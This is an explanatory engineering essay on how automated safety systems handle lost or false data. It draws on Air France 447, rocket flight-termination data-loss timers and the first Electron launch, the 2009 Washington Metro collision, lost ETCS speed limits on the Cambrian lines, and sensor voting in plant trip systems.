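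According to the final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), the pilot at the controls then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. The BEA found that the two pilots had no training in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They did not use the procedure for that situation, and they never recognised the stall.

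The stall warning also failed because the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Silence could therefore mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers had no valid reading. The A330 was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below that limit during the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back.

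### Should automation ever give up?

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby complains that current automation "dumps a difficult situation in the pilot's lap, without warning". Human pilots hand over with a fixed exchange, "your airplane" and "my airplane", so that both know who is flying. Rushby thinks automation should hand over at least this clearly, and that future systems will have to go further and keep flying when it becomes difficult.

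In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA that Rushby co-wrote, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) consider airliners in which a computer replaces one of the two pilots. The remaining pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire or looking for a fault, so the computer can't assume that somebody is free to take over. They also point out that safety analyses of today's aircraft mostly assume that handing control to the pilot is safe.

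Alves and colleagues propose a "never give up" mode. After losing airspeed data, the computer would offer to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust constant, as the procedure for human pilots requires. It would abandon the original flight plan and try to land as soon as possible, and air traffic control would treat the flight as an emergency. Nobody could certify that flying this way is safe, so Alves and colleagues would relax the certification requirements for such situations.

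Air France 447 strongly supports this proposal. The aircraft's attitude instruments did not depend on the pitot tubes and kept working. An autopilot that held pitch and thrust for about a minute would probably have kept the aircraft safe until the airspeed readings returned. But Rushby's claim that there was "no truly safe way to fly" goes too far. The BEA reviewed earlier cases in which airliners of the same family lost airspeed data and their crews kept control.

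Alves and colleagues suggest that a computer might do slightly better than holding pitch and thrust constant by combining old airspeed data with current groundspeed. If the last good airspeed reading was 470 knots at a groundspeed of 480, the tailwind was 10 knots. If the groundspeed later falls to 475, the airspeed should be about 465. The error in this estimate equals the change in wind since the last good reading, which may be large near a thunderstorm. At high altitude the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is small, so the computer could rely on the estimate only briefly.

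The original MCAS kept lowering the nose for as long as the sensor gave a high reading. Rushby's proposed mode would also persist, but it begins when the computer has detected a fault, and it then uses a behaviour that does not need the faulty data. MCAS had not detected a fault, and every command it gave depended on the bad sensor. Persistence is only useful if the automation meets both conditions, so MCAS is not a counterexample to Rushby's proposal.

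Auto GCAS shows that some automation should simply disengage. It can do so without a handover because it was not flying the aircraft, and the pilot's task stays the same. But if an autopilot disconnects and nobody takes the controls, nobody is flying. For an airliner with two pilots, a reasonable compromise would be for the autopilot to announce the fault and hold the aircraft steady until a pilot explicitly takes control. A pilot who was ready could take over at once. If nobody answered, the autopilot would keep holding the aircraft steady instead of treating silence as acceptance.

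Alves and colleagues warn that, under their proposal, manufacturers might use the relaxed requirements to avoid certifying difficult cases properly, or the mode might switch on when nothing was wrong. To address the second risk, they propose an independent monitor that checks the flight against simple rules, for example, that the landing gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots except in an emergency.

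That rule needs an airspeed reading, so the monitor could lose some of its data in the kind of failure that calls for the "never give up" mode. Separate software would not help if both programs read the same blocked probes. Rushby's slides leave open whether the monitor should share sensors with the system it checks, and warn that false alarms are dangerous as well as annoying. Until somebody solves this problem, the case for never giving up is strongest for simple behaviours such as holding pitch and thrust, which need little data and do limited harm if they start by mistake.

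## How long a rocket may fly without tracking data

A rocket climbing to orbit cannot hold steady while someone works out why its data have stopped, as an airliner sometimes can. If it turns off course under power, it can endanger people far from the launch site. Launch operators therefore authorize a safety officer or an onboard computer to end the flight, which is called flight termination. Making that decision well requires knowing where the rocket is. When the tracking data stop, US regulations let the rocket keep flying for a time that analysts have calculated before launch. If the data have not returned by then, the flight must end, even if nothing else suggests a fault.

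### How a flight ends

A flight safety system has two main parts, according to guidance in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. One tracks the rocket, and the other terminates the flight by breaking up the rocket with explosives or shutting down its engines.

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), which explains one way to comply with the current regulations, assumes that some hazardous debris will reach the surface even after a flight is terminated, so it matters where the flight ends. Before launch, analysts set flight safety limits that the rocket must not cross. Some limits apply to the rocket's position and others to its instantaneous impact point, the place where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, the system must terminate the flight.

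Whether a rocket needs a termination system depends on its conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. If this number exceeds 0.001 for people outside the operator's control, the operator must be able to end the flight, unless the rocket has a good enough record. If it exceeds 0.01, the termination system must meet a stricter standard, and analysts may then assume that the system works 99.9% of the time.

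### The data-loss countdown

The older US regulation, Part 417, required analysts to calculate a "data loss flight time". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* defines this as the shortest time a rocket under thrust could take to go from normal flight to a condition where its debris might reach a protected area. Analysts repeated the calculation along the planned path because this time changes as the rocket climbs.

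The newer regulation, Part 450, took effect in March 2021. It replaced several sections of detailed instructions with one section on what the flight abort rules must achieve (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021, *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*). Operators still have to plan for lost data, and the Part 417 calculation remains an acceptable way to do it. In the method the FAA describes, a timer starts when all tracking data stop, and the flight ends when the timer reaches zero.

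To set the timer, analysts simulate malfunctions that begin at various points on the rocket's normal path. They discard the simulations in which the rocket breaks up before it reaches a limit. For each period of the flight, the shortest time to a limit in the remaining simulations is the longest gap in tracking data they can allow, usually rounded down to a whole second.

The decision is hard because nobody can tell during the gap why the data stopped. If a receiver has failed and the rocket is working normally, ending the flight adds danger, even over open ocean, where there are ships and aircraft. If a malfunction has cut off the data and turned the rocket off course, ending the flight may save lives.

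Waiting helps to separate these cases. Suppose that of 1,000 data losses, 999 are harmless and one comes from a malfunction. Suppose also that 99% of the harmless gaps end within a few seconds, and that the malfunction's never ends. After those few seconds, about ten harmless gaps and the one malfunction remain, so the probability of a malfunction has risen from 0.1% to about 9%. The numbers are invented, but the FAA relies on similar reasoning when it advises that the timer should outlast 99% of the gaps that operators expect in normal flight. The allowed time D therefore has two bounds:

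T_return ≤ D ≤ T_limit

Here T_return is the time by which, with 99% confidence, expected gaps in tracking data should have ended, and T_limit is the shortest time in which a malfunctioning rocket could reach a limit. If T_return is larger than T_limit, no timer setting can outlast the expected gaps and still expire before the rocket could reach a limit. The operator then has to refine the analysis, move the limits or change the mission. It is much better to discover this conflict before launch than to leave an officer to deal with it during flight without tracking data.

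The allowed time also depends on what the rocket was doing when the data stopped:

| Last known condition | Time allowed under the FAA's guidance |
|---|---|
| On its normal path | The shortest time in which a malfunction could take it to a limit |
| Off its normal path, but still able to achieve a mission objective | Usually a second or less, unless a fuller analysis supports more |
| Too far off to achieve any objective | None, unless its debris could hit a populated area |
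| Passing over a populated area | At least until a normal rocket would have passed, plus a few seconds |
| In orbit, or unable to reach a limit | No countdown |

When tracking data is lost, the system lets the rocket keep flying for a limited time (it fails open) and then ends the flight (it fails closed). It waits longer over a town, because ending the flight there could cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.

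A rocket that is off course but still being tracked may be allowed to fly for longer than a healthy one without tracking data. The FAA gives the example of an Ariane 5 that took off in the wrong direction in January 2018. It says such a rocket should continue if the risk along its actual path is acceptable. Analysts can calculate that risk because they know where the rocket is.

The guidance is less clear about other missing readings. Before a rocket flies over a large populated area, it may have to pass a checkpoint, which the FAA calls a "conditional limit". The rocket may cross unless a critical reading, such as the pressure in a tank, is outside its expected range or shows that the mission cannot succeed. Under that wording, a missing pressure reading would not stop the rocket. The older *Overflight gate analysis* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) instead describes a gate that a "normally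 performing" rocket may pass through, so the rocket must be shown to be healthy. The FAA does ask operators to specify which data they require in each condition, so a careful operator could require a pressure reading before the rocket crosses.

### A worked example

Suppose a rocket is 40 km from a limit when its data stop. It is not moving towards the limit, but a malfunction could accelerate it in that direction at 20 m/s². Starting from rest, an object covers a distance of ½at² in time t, so the rocket reaches the limit after

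t = √(2 × 40,000 / 20) ≈ 63 seconds

If the termination command and the break-up take 5 seconds, the timer should run for no more than about 58 seconds.

This simple version leaves out any speed the rocket already has towards the limit. A rocket already moving towards the limit at 500 m/s would reach it in 43 seconds, so the timer would have to be set to 38 seconds.

A limit on the impact point makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the rocket would take 300 seconds to fall to the surface after its engine stopped. Every 1 m/s of sideways speed then moves its impact point by 300 metres. After t seconds of sideways acceleration, the impact point has moved by 10t² + 6,000t metres, ignoring the curvature of the Earth. The impact point crosses a limit 40 km away in about 6.6 seconds, when the rocket has moved sideways by less than half a kilometre. Subtracting 5 seconds leaves 1.6 seconds.

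A real analysis must also account for the spread of the debris and uncertainty about the rocket's last position. Some corrections lengthen the allowed time. For example, a rocket cannot turn sideways instantly, and a sharp turn low in the atmosphere may tear it apart. Subtracting 5 seconds for delays may also be unnecessary, because Part 450 already requires analysts to allow for delays when they set the limits.

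### The first Electron launch

On May 25, 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron, a small two-stage rocket, from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. Four minutes later, at an altitude of 224 km, a contractor's ground equipment lost contact with the rocket. Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (2017) reports that it disappeared from the safety officer's screen. The officer followed procedure by sending the command to shut down the second-stage engine.

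The rocket was healthy and on course for orbit. Rocket Lab attributed the termination to a "data loss time out" in a statement carried by SpaceNews. The device that turned radio signals into tracking data could not repair damaged parts of a message because the contractor had not switched on forward error correction, so much of the position data arrived corrupted. Rocket Lab's own equipment had no similar loss, and when engineers replayed the recorded signals through a correctly configured device, the problem disappeared.

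The rocket broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere, according to the NZ Herald. Rocket Lab was charging $4.9 million for an Electron flight at the time, but this one carried no customer satellite. The company spent two months on the investigation. It still got most of what it wanted from the test, including readings from about 25,000 channels. Its chief executive, Peter Beck, noted that the flight had also tested the termination system. A second Electron reached orbit in early 2018, the first of 11 successful launches in a row, according to The Space Review.

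The rocket needed no major changes. Rocket Lab said it had introduced procedures to prevent a repeat but did not describe them. Beck blamed the loss on "an incorrect tick box", which is accurate but leaves out the weakness of an arrangement in which the officer relied on one wrongly configured device to follow the flight while the company had usable data from its own.

Because the screen was blank, the officer was right to end the flight. An exception for a rocket that had looked healthy a minute earlier would defeat the purpose of the countdown, since a rocket usually looks healthy until it fails. It would be better to approve a second source of data before launch and write down when the officer may rely on it. The FAA's guidance permits this if the second source can show that the rocket is still flying normally. If the launch company supplies those data, somebody independent should check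 the equipment, because the company has an interest in keeping its rocket flying.

### Moving the decision on board

Officers also take time to react. The FAA says this is usually the longest part of the total delay and is highly uncertain. Hardware delays are typically less than a second. The FAA also says officers tend to react more slowly if the rocket looked normal before the failure, and it wants operators to measure reaction times by showing officers simulated malfunctions.

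An autonomous flight safety system moves the decision to a computer on the rocket. Parker (2019), in *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, says that removing the officer gains 3 to 5 seconds. That would hardly matter with 58 seconds available, but it would matter a lot in the case where only 1.6 seconds remained. The autonomous system also lets operators do without radar and command stations on the ground, which are expensive to maintain.

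The computer gets its position from satellite navigation (GPS) and inertial sensors. A failure like the one in 2017 should not end a flight, because the decision to terminate no longer depends on data sent over the radio link to the ground. The 2017 Electron was carrying one of NASA's autonomous units as an experiment, but the unit did not control the termination system.

Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes a NASA prototype in which range safety officials still decide the rules, and engineers load them as a file for each mission. One of these, the "green-time rule", implements the data-loss countdown in software by setting how long the rocket may fly without valid new tracking data.

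Losing one sensor does not have to start the countdown. The prototype could switch to another sensor, and NASA Tech Briefs describes a navigation filter that keeps producing a position and velocity from the inertial sensors after GPS fails. The error then grows with time: if an inertial sensor's acceleration reading is off by 0.01 m/s², the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. The filter also estimates its own error, and the safety software can use that estimate to determine when to stop using the filter's output.

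If every source fails, the computer waits until the allowed time expires and then must end the flight. Simpson's prototype also leaned towards termination when its processors disagreed, firing on a majority vote or a tie. This makes a missed termination less likely but a needless one more likely, although Parker lists preventing accidental termination among the later system's key requirements.

Two early tests showed why false data need separate attention. On a small research rocket in April 2006, one type of GPS receiver lost its signal at ignition and never recovered it, yet the safety rules worked as expected. On a SpaceX Falcon 1 in March 2007, a GPS fault caused one of the two processors to register first-stage burnout too early. The second fault is more worrying because a countdown for missing data does not start while false data keep arriving.

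Some autonomous systems also cannot tell whether the rocket was on its normal path when the data stopped. For these systems, the FAA requires analysts to assume the rocket may already have been at a limit, so the allowed time is the shortest time it could take to get from the limit to a populated area. If a town lies 10 km beyond the limit in the first worked example, the allowed time is about 32 seconds instead of 63. To regain the lost time, the operator may have to move the limit further from the town.

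### What people still decide

An autonomous system first controlled flight termination on a launch in February 2017. Rocket Lab's Electron switched to autonomous termination on December 6, 2019, after several flights on which the computer made decisions but could not act on them. Rocket Lab said in an announcement carried by SpaceNews that the system replaced "traditional human-in-the-loop monitoring". In January 2023, an Electron launched from Virginia with a newer unit that, according to NASA, had never flown before.

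Parker lists the jobs that stay with people. Before launch, they confirm that the computer has the right rules, the area is clear and the weather is acceptable. Afterwards, they review the data and investigate any accident. The list does not include ending a flight or cancelling a termination, although on crewed missions the system may advise the crew instead of acting on its own.

An officer could end a flight that looked dangerous in a way no numerical rule covered, but could not let one continue after the countdown expired. The move to onboard computers therefore mainly removes the power to stop a flight on judgement. The FAA calls this judgement an important precaution against unforeseen failures, but does not allow operators to rely on it for foreseeable ones. Simpson wrote that the new system had to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind" and that no requirements for this existed yet.

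Checking the rules before launch has therefore become more important. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a list of documents for launch companies, includes test cases for validating each mission's rule file. It also includes a template for the display that safety staff watch during an autonomous flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US military test ranges use, added material on the data that autonomous systems send to the ground.

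The FAA (2026) announced on March 17 that all US launch licensing now falls under Part 450. Companies with older licences, including Rocket Lab for Electron, had until March 9 to switch. Part 450 permits both human officers and onboard computers. An operator could combine them by letting the computer enforce the countdown and giving an officer a separate command to end the flight. The officer could then use judgement in failures nobody foresaw, but the operator would again have to pay for ground command stations, and an officer could again destroy a healthy rocket by mistake.

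## Lost speed limits and undetected trains on railways

A train, unlike a rocket, can usually stop and stay where it is without endangering anyone. Railway engineers have therefore followed the convention for more than a century that equipment must show the track as occupied and stop approaching trains if a wire breaks, the power fails or an expected signal does not arrive. They call a failure that makes the railway less safe a wrong-side failure.

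The fail-safe convention does not protect against a false signal that looks valid. Such a signal led to nine deaths on the Washington metro in 2009. Designers can also forget to apply the convention to newer kinds of information. In 2017 a signalling computer in Wales lost its list of temporary speed limits, and trains kept running without them.

### How a track circuit detects a train

Engineers divide a line into electrically separate blocks. In the simplest track circuit, which the American engineer William Robinson patented in 1872, a battery at one end of a block sends a current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the far end, and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay up against gravity, which indicates that the block is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier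 path. The relay loses most of its current and drops, which sets the signals behind the train to stop.

A flat battery, a cut wire or a broken rail also makes the relay drop. The block therefore counts as occupied unless the circuit continuously shows that it is empty. As a result, trains occasionally stop needlessly on empty track.

*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an electronic version of this circuit. Metrorail, the Washington metro, has about 3,000 of them. A transmitter puts a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of the block, and a receiver at the other end raises the relay if the signal has the right strength and code. The system uses the relay positions to work out a safe speed for each train, then sends it through the rails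 of the block the train occupies. A train that receives no speed command defaults to 0 mph and stops.

### The collision at Fort Totten

On the afternoon of June 22, 2009, train 214 was approaching Fort Totten station at about 25 mph, behind another train. When it entered block B2-304, which is 738 feet long, the block's relay stayed up, indicating that the block was vacant. Metrorail sends speed commands only to blocks it detects as occupied, so train 214 received none and stopped. Its six cars, each about 75 feet long, fit entirely inside the block.

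Train 112 had stopped further back. Because the track ahead appeared clear, the system commanded it to travel at 55 mph. The train set off automatically and hit train 214 at about 49 mph, crushing 63 feet of train 112's front car. Nine people died, including the driver of train 112, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

Train 214 had failed closed by stopping when its speed commands disappeared, which made the situation worse because it stayed in a block where the system did not detect it. For five days the system had failed to detect almost every train that entered that block, but those trains had been moving fast enough to coast into the next one, where the system detected them again. Stopping is a safe default only if the system also warns the trains behind.

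The false signal came from transistors in the track circuit's own transmitter, which produced bursts of unwanted current known as parasitic oscillation. The bursts leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver's electronics without passing through the rails. They were synchronised with the real signal, so the receiver accepted them and raised the relay, even though the train's wheels were diverting the real signal as they should.

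The designers had provided for the loss of the signal. They also needed to show that only an empty track could produce a valid signal, which is much harder. A 1980 safety analysis for Metrorail had identified events that could lead to collisions, but the NTSB found that it did not examine failures inside the track circuits.

### Four years of warnings

In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a standing train and, later, the next train to stop there. Both times, the driver of the following train saw the danger and braked. The drivers estimated that one train stopped about 50 feet short and the other about 20. An engineer learned of the failures about an hour and a half later because he overheard somebody mention the emergency braking.

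Engineers replaced every component of that circuit without finding the cause. When investigators tested the old parts in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988.

Engineers introduced two good precautions after the Rosslyn incident. They told maintenance crews to test circuits by connecting the rails in the middle of a block as well as at the end, because a circuit could work at its ends and still miss a train between them. They also wrote a program to search stored data for impossible movements. A four-car train cannot clear a block within three seconds of entering the next one, so if a block became "vacant" that quickly, its circuit had probably stopped detecting the train. But none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about the new test, and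 Metrorail had no records showing that anyone ran the program every month, as its developers had recommended.

On June 17, 2009, a crew replaced a component of block B2-304 and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent. At that setting the oscillation was strong enough to hold the relay up. The crew leader said they had tested three points in the block and watched two trains pass without a problem, but stored data showed that the circuit had missed the first train. Other technicians then tested only the transmitter end, where the circuit still worked. The crew had also reported that the circuit was flickering between vacant and occupied, but nobody acted on the resulting work order before the collision.

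Controllers could not have been expected to notice any one track circuit alarm. The control centre received about 8,000 a week, or one every 75 seconds, and about 100 faulty circuits produced most of them. Metrorail had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted them after a minute if nobody responded.

Faulty circuits also created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train that had disappeared from all its blocks for 30 seconds, and it raised no alarm when it did so. The same rule could delete a real train that the circuits had lost. Software that kept each train's last known position could have raised an alarm instead, because a train can't leave the line between two stations. The part of the system that set speeds did not use past positions either.

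### What the driver could do

Investigators found that the driver of train 112 had pressed the emergency brake button, but the train had no data recorder, so they could not establish exactly when. They recreated the scene with two similar trains and found that a driver could see part of the standing train from 1,180 feet away, but a curve hid the full view until 470 feet. Braking immediately at 470 feet would still have led to a collision at about 24 mph, and braking three seconds later to one at about 44 mph.

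If the train was travelling at 55 mph, these figures imply that it needed nearly 600 feet to stop. The driver might therefore have prevented the collision by braking within about seven seconds of her first partial view of the other train. But in that time she would have had to recognise that the other train was standing still and that the automatic system, which had just started her own train, had failed to detect it. A passenger remembered the driver announcing that they had stopped for a train ahead. She could not have seen that train, so the NTSB thought she was probably relying on her experience of the system. When the speed command returned, she had good reason to think that the track had cleared.

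The drivers at Rosslyn prevented collisions, so a driver can be a useful last defence against this kind of fault. But Metrorail could not rely on drivers, because whether they could stop in time depended on the curve of the track and the speed of the train.

NTSB recommended that Metrorail remove all track circuit modules of the type that failed and analyse every foreseeable way the system could fail to detect a train. Three weeks after the collision, it had already urged Metrorail to check track data in real time. Technicians tested 1,482 circuits later that year and found 82 with the same type of oscillation as at Fort Totten. In eight of these, the oscillation was strong enough to need correction.

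### The speed limits that did not reload

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European Train Control System (ETCS). A computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a particular stretch of track, together with the speed limits there. A screen in the cab shows the driver the maximum speed, and the equipment on the train enforces it.

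Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated the loss of some of those limits. According to its report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), seven temporary limits were in force in October 2017, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train and get across.

Just after 11 p.m. on October 19, the block centre restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of track that it had already given up to another train. The programmers had built in this restart as a precaution for such conflicts. It erased the temporary speed limits, which were held in volatile memory. A second system, GEST, which signallers use to enter the limits, should have sent them again but did not. The block centre handled the unloaded list as if it were empty and operated with no temporary limits.

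Three trains ran over the affected line the next morning without their drivers reporting anything wrong. At about 10:02, a fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. The limits had been missing for nearly 11 hours. Nobody was hurt, but if people at a crossing first see a train when it is 100 metres away, they have 12 seconds to get clear at 30 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

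### Why the signallers' screen was wrong

GEST's software ran as several threads, which are parts of a program that work separately. One thread exchanged messages with the block centre and another with the signallers' screen. The "Operation thread" passed the speed limits between these two and compared the block centre's list with what the signallers had entered. RAIB concluded that the Operation thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. Engineers reproduced the symptoms in a laboratory by deliberately stopping the thread. The cause of the stoppage remains uncertain because staff deleted the database and overwrote some of the logs while trying to restore the service.

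The two outer threads sent messages every half second and would have raised an alarm if either connection had failed. Nothing monitored the Operation thread. The messages showed that both connections were working, but not that any speed limits were passing between them.

The Operation thread sent the screen only changes to the list. When it stopped, the screen kept the old list and marked every limit with the green flag used for limits that the block centre was applying. Before trains could run again, signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list and press a button to unlock the block centre. The software should have disabled the button if the lists did not match, but the fault left it enabled. The signallers therefore approved the restart using stale information. The only clue on their screen was that the green flags all came back at once instead of one by one, and nobody had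 asked them to watch for that.

ETCS has to enforce speed limits to safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST was designed only to level 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference, but this could work only if the check was independent of the upload. Suppose the upload fails once in 1,000 restarts and the check misses one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, they fail together once in a million restarts, but if one fault causes both to fail, as the stopped thread did, they fail together once in 1,000.

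Nobody had written this need for independence into the requirements. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain, who probably did not know that the two paths had to be separate, wrote the program. The hazard analysis missed the problem, and the validation tests did not cover it. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised a concern in the most serious category because it had not seen a full safety assessment of the French version on which GEST was based. It closed the concern after receiving a review of that version by the French railway SNCF.

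Engineers on the French version later moved the temporary speed limits into memory that survives a restart, because signallers on the French line had no GEST screen on which to check them. This was a more reliable safeguard than a check by people, but Ansaldo thought the Cambrian lines did not need it because their signallers could check the limits.

### Why the trains kept moving

Network Rail, which owns the line, told RAIB that in most of the block centre's other software failures, it failed to send a movement authority. A train without a new authority has to stop at the end of its old one, so these failures cause delay without creating a hazard.

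A movement authority is a permission, and a temporary speed limit is an exception to it. A train stops if the permission is lost, but it can go faster if the exception is lost. Errors of the second kind are harder to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued about computer files. I think the block centre should have withheld normal movement authorities until it had received a complete list of temporary limits, even if the list was empty. It could have let trains run at 30 km/h in the meantime.

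RAIB made five recommendations. It advised Network Rail to set up a mandatory safety procedure for buying critical software, improve how the industry learns from software failures, and make sure staff on the Cambrian lines preserve data after a failure. It advised Hitachi STS, which had taken over Ansaldo, to review its safety processes and find a technical way to keep the speed limits correct after a restart.

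Three of these recommendations were closed by June 2023, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023). The other two followed in March 2024. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, reports that the block centre now keeps temporary limits in memory that survives a restart. Network Rail has used this version since May 2022. Until then, staff relied on manual procedures, which at first included re-entering every limit and sending out a test train after each restart.

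The letter also describes an older arrangement on HS1, the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel. Staff there can set a temporary speed limit with a physical switch in a trackside equipment room and padlock the switch, which is not affected when the signalling computers restart. When the control system restarts, it reads the current limits back from the equipment that enforces them, so the signallers' screen should match what trains are receiving.

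### How ETCS handles radio silence

Trains can also lose contact with the block centre altogether. Under the ETCS specification, SUBSET-026, the train measures the age of the last valid message it received. If that age exceeds a set time, the train can do nothing, apply the normal service brake, or "trip", which means applying the emergency brake until the train has stopped.

The authorities responsible for the line choose how long the radio can be silent before a train reacts, and what the reaction is. These settings are among ETCS's "national values", which trackside equipment sends to the train, so the same train can react differently after crossing a border. If the train has no valid national values, it uses the specification's defaults of unlimited time and no reaction, so the system fails open.

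The train already has a movement authority with a fixed end, which limits the risk of continuing without radio contact. Losing contact cannot extend that authority, so the train will brake to stop at its end whether or not the radio returns. The danger comes from anything that has changed since the last message. If a signaller sends an emergency stop because a car is stuck on a crossing, a train without radio contact won't receive it.

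A shorter time limit reduces that danger but causes more needless stops. At 200 km/h, a train travels about 1.1 km in 20 seconds. If it has 10 km of authority left and no time limit, it could run for three minutes before reaching the end, or slightly longer with braking. A 20-second limit would start the brakes much sooner, but it would also stop healthy trains wherever radio coverage was poor, perhaps in a tunnel. Where engineers know there is no coverage, trackside equipment can announce a "radio hole" in advance, and the train suspends the timer while it passes through.

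A country with reliable radio and busy level crossings has good reason to choose braking. On a remote line with patchy coverage, doing nothing may be safer overall. Leaving the choice to each country is therefore reasonable, but I find the default harder to defend. A train may lack valid national values because of a fault, and it then uses the most permissive setting.

### Moving a train without full protection

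Stopping every train until engineers find a fault could strand passengers for hours, so railways let people move trains under stricter rules. On the Cambrian lines, signallers and drivers used verbal and written instructions while technicians tried to restore the speed limits. Normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m., after a driver took a test train slowly through the area and confirmed that the limits appeared in the cab.

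ETCS has a mode called "Staff Responsible" for moving a train without a normal movement authority. The driver becomes responsible for checking that the track is clear, while the equipment enforces a maximum speed. The default is 40 km/h, but each country can set its own limit. The signaller's authorisation matters because the driver cannot see whether another train is coming or points are in the wrong position.

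On Metrorail, a driver in manual mode who had lost speed commands could continue at up to 14 mph with the control centre's permission. At the braking rate implied by the Fort Totten tests, a train at that speed would stop in about 80 feet, including two seconds for the driver to react. A driver with 470 feet of clear view could therefore easily have prevented the collision. The low speed limit makes it realistic for the driver's eyesight to replace the missing signal.

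Drivers had no general right to choose how to run their trains. The driver of train 214 was using manual mode against Metrorail's rules because he did not trust the automatic system to stop correctly at stations. He argued that drivers had final responsibility for their passengers' safety. The NTSB replied that rules giving drivers this responsibility are meant for unusual circumstances in which following another rule would create a danger. The driver's low speed helps to explain why the train stopped inside the faulty block, but his choice of manual mode did not cause the track circuit to fail.

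Maintenance staff had the authority to take a faulty circuit out of service, which could have prevented the accident. Technicians had done this with another circuit near Fort Totten in January 2008. But the supervisor of the crew that worked on B2-304 could not recall technicians ever closing a section of track because of a failed test or a flickering circuit. He told investigators that he would have wanted them to shut it down and deal with the consequences later, but that "the mentality now is move trains".

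## How plant and reactor trip systems count a failed sensor

Like a train, a chemical plant or nuclear reactor can usually be stopped safely. A trip system does this automatically when a pressure, temperature or other reading passes a set limit. Because a needless shutdown is expensive and restarting carries risks, engineers often install several sensors and design the system to trip only if enough of them read past the limit. They then have to decide how to count a failed sensor.

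### How a trip system works

The plant's ordinary control system is the complex controller, and the trip system is the monitor and fallback. Sensors take the readings, a logic solver counts how many are past the limit, and "final elements" such as valves carry out the shutdown.

Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) explains that engineers usually wire trip systems so that electric power keeps the plant running. A broken wire opens the circuit and shuts the plant down. Compressed air can hold shutoff valves open in the same way, so they close if the air line breaks. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in when circuit breakers cut the power.

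A component can fail safely or dangerously. A safe failure, such as the broken air line, shuts the plant down when there is no hazard. Process engineers call this shutdown a spurious trip. A dangerous failure stops the trip system from acting when it should. A jammed ball inside a valve, for example, has no visible effect until the valve has to close, so technicians test the equipment at regular intervals to find such faults.

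Trip logic is deliberately simple. The main standard for process plants is IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2003. For one kind of general-purpose controller adapted for safety work, IEC (2003) required an assessment showing that the controller did not use artificial intelligence.

### What voting gains and costs

With two sensors, engineers can let either one trip the plant ("one-out-of-two") or require both ("two-out-of-two"). With three, they commonly require any two ("two-out-of-three").

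Let λ be the rate at which a sensor develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and T the time between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that one sensor has failed is about λt, as long as this is small. Its average over the whole interval is λT/2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive formulas for the other arrangements from the same assumptions:

- One-out-of-two fails only if both sensors have failed. The chance at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3.
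- Two-out-of-two fails if either sensor has failed. The chance is about 2λt, which averages λT.
- Two-out-of-three fails if any of the three possible pairs has failed. The chance is about 3(λt)², which averages (λT)².

An article by the engineer Partha Mondal in the Q2 2024 issue of *PTQ*, a refining industry magazine, works through an example with λ = 0.02 a year and T = 1 year. It assumes that each sensor also has 0.01 safe failures a year.

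| Arrangement | Chance of failing on demand | Value in the example | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
| Two-out-of-two | λT | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Compared with a single sensor, one-out-of-two voting makes a missed trip 75 times less likely but doubles spurious trips. Two-out-of-two voting makes spurious trips about 100 times rarer but doubles the chance of a missed trip. Two-out-of-three voting is much better than a single sensor at avoiding both, which is why it is popular despite its cost.

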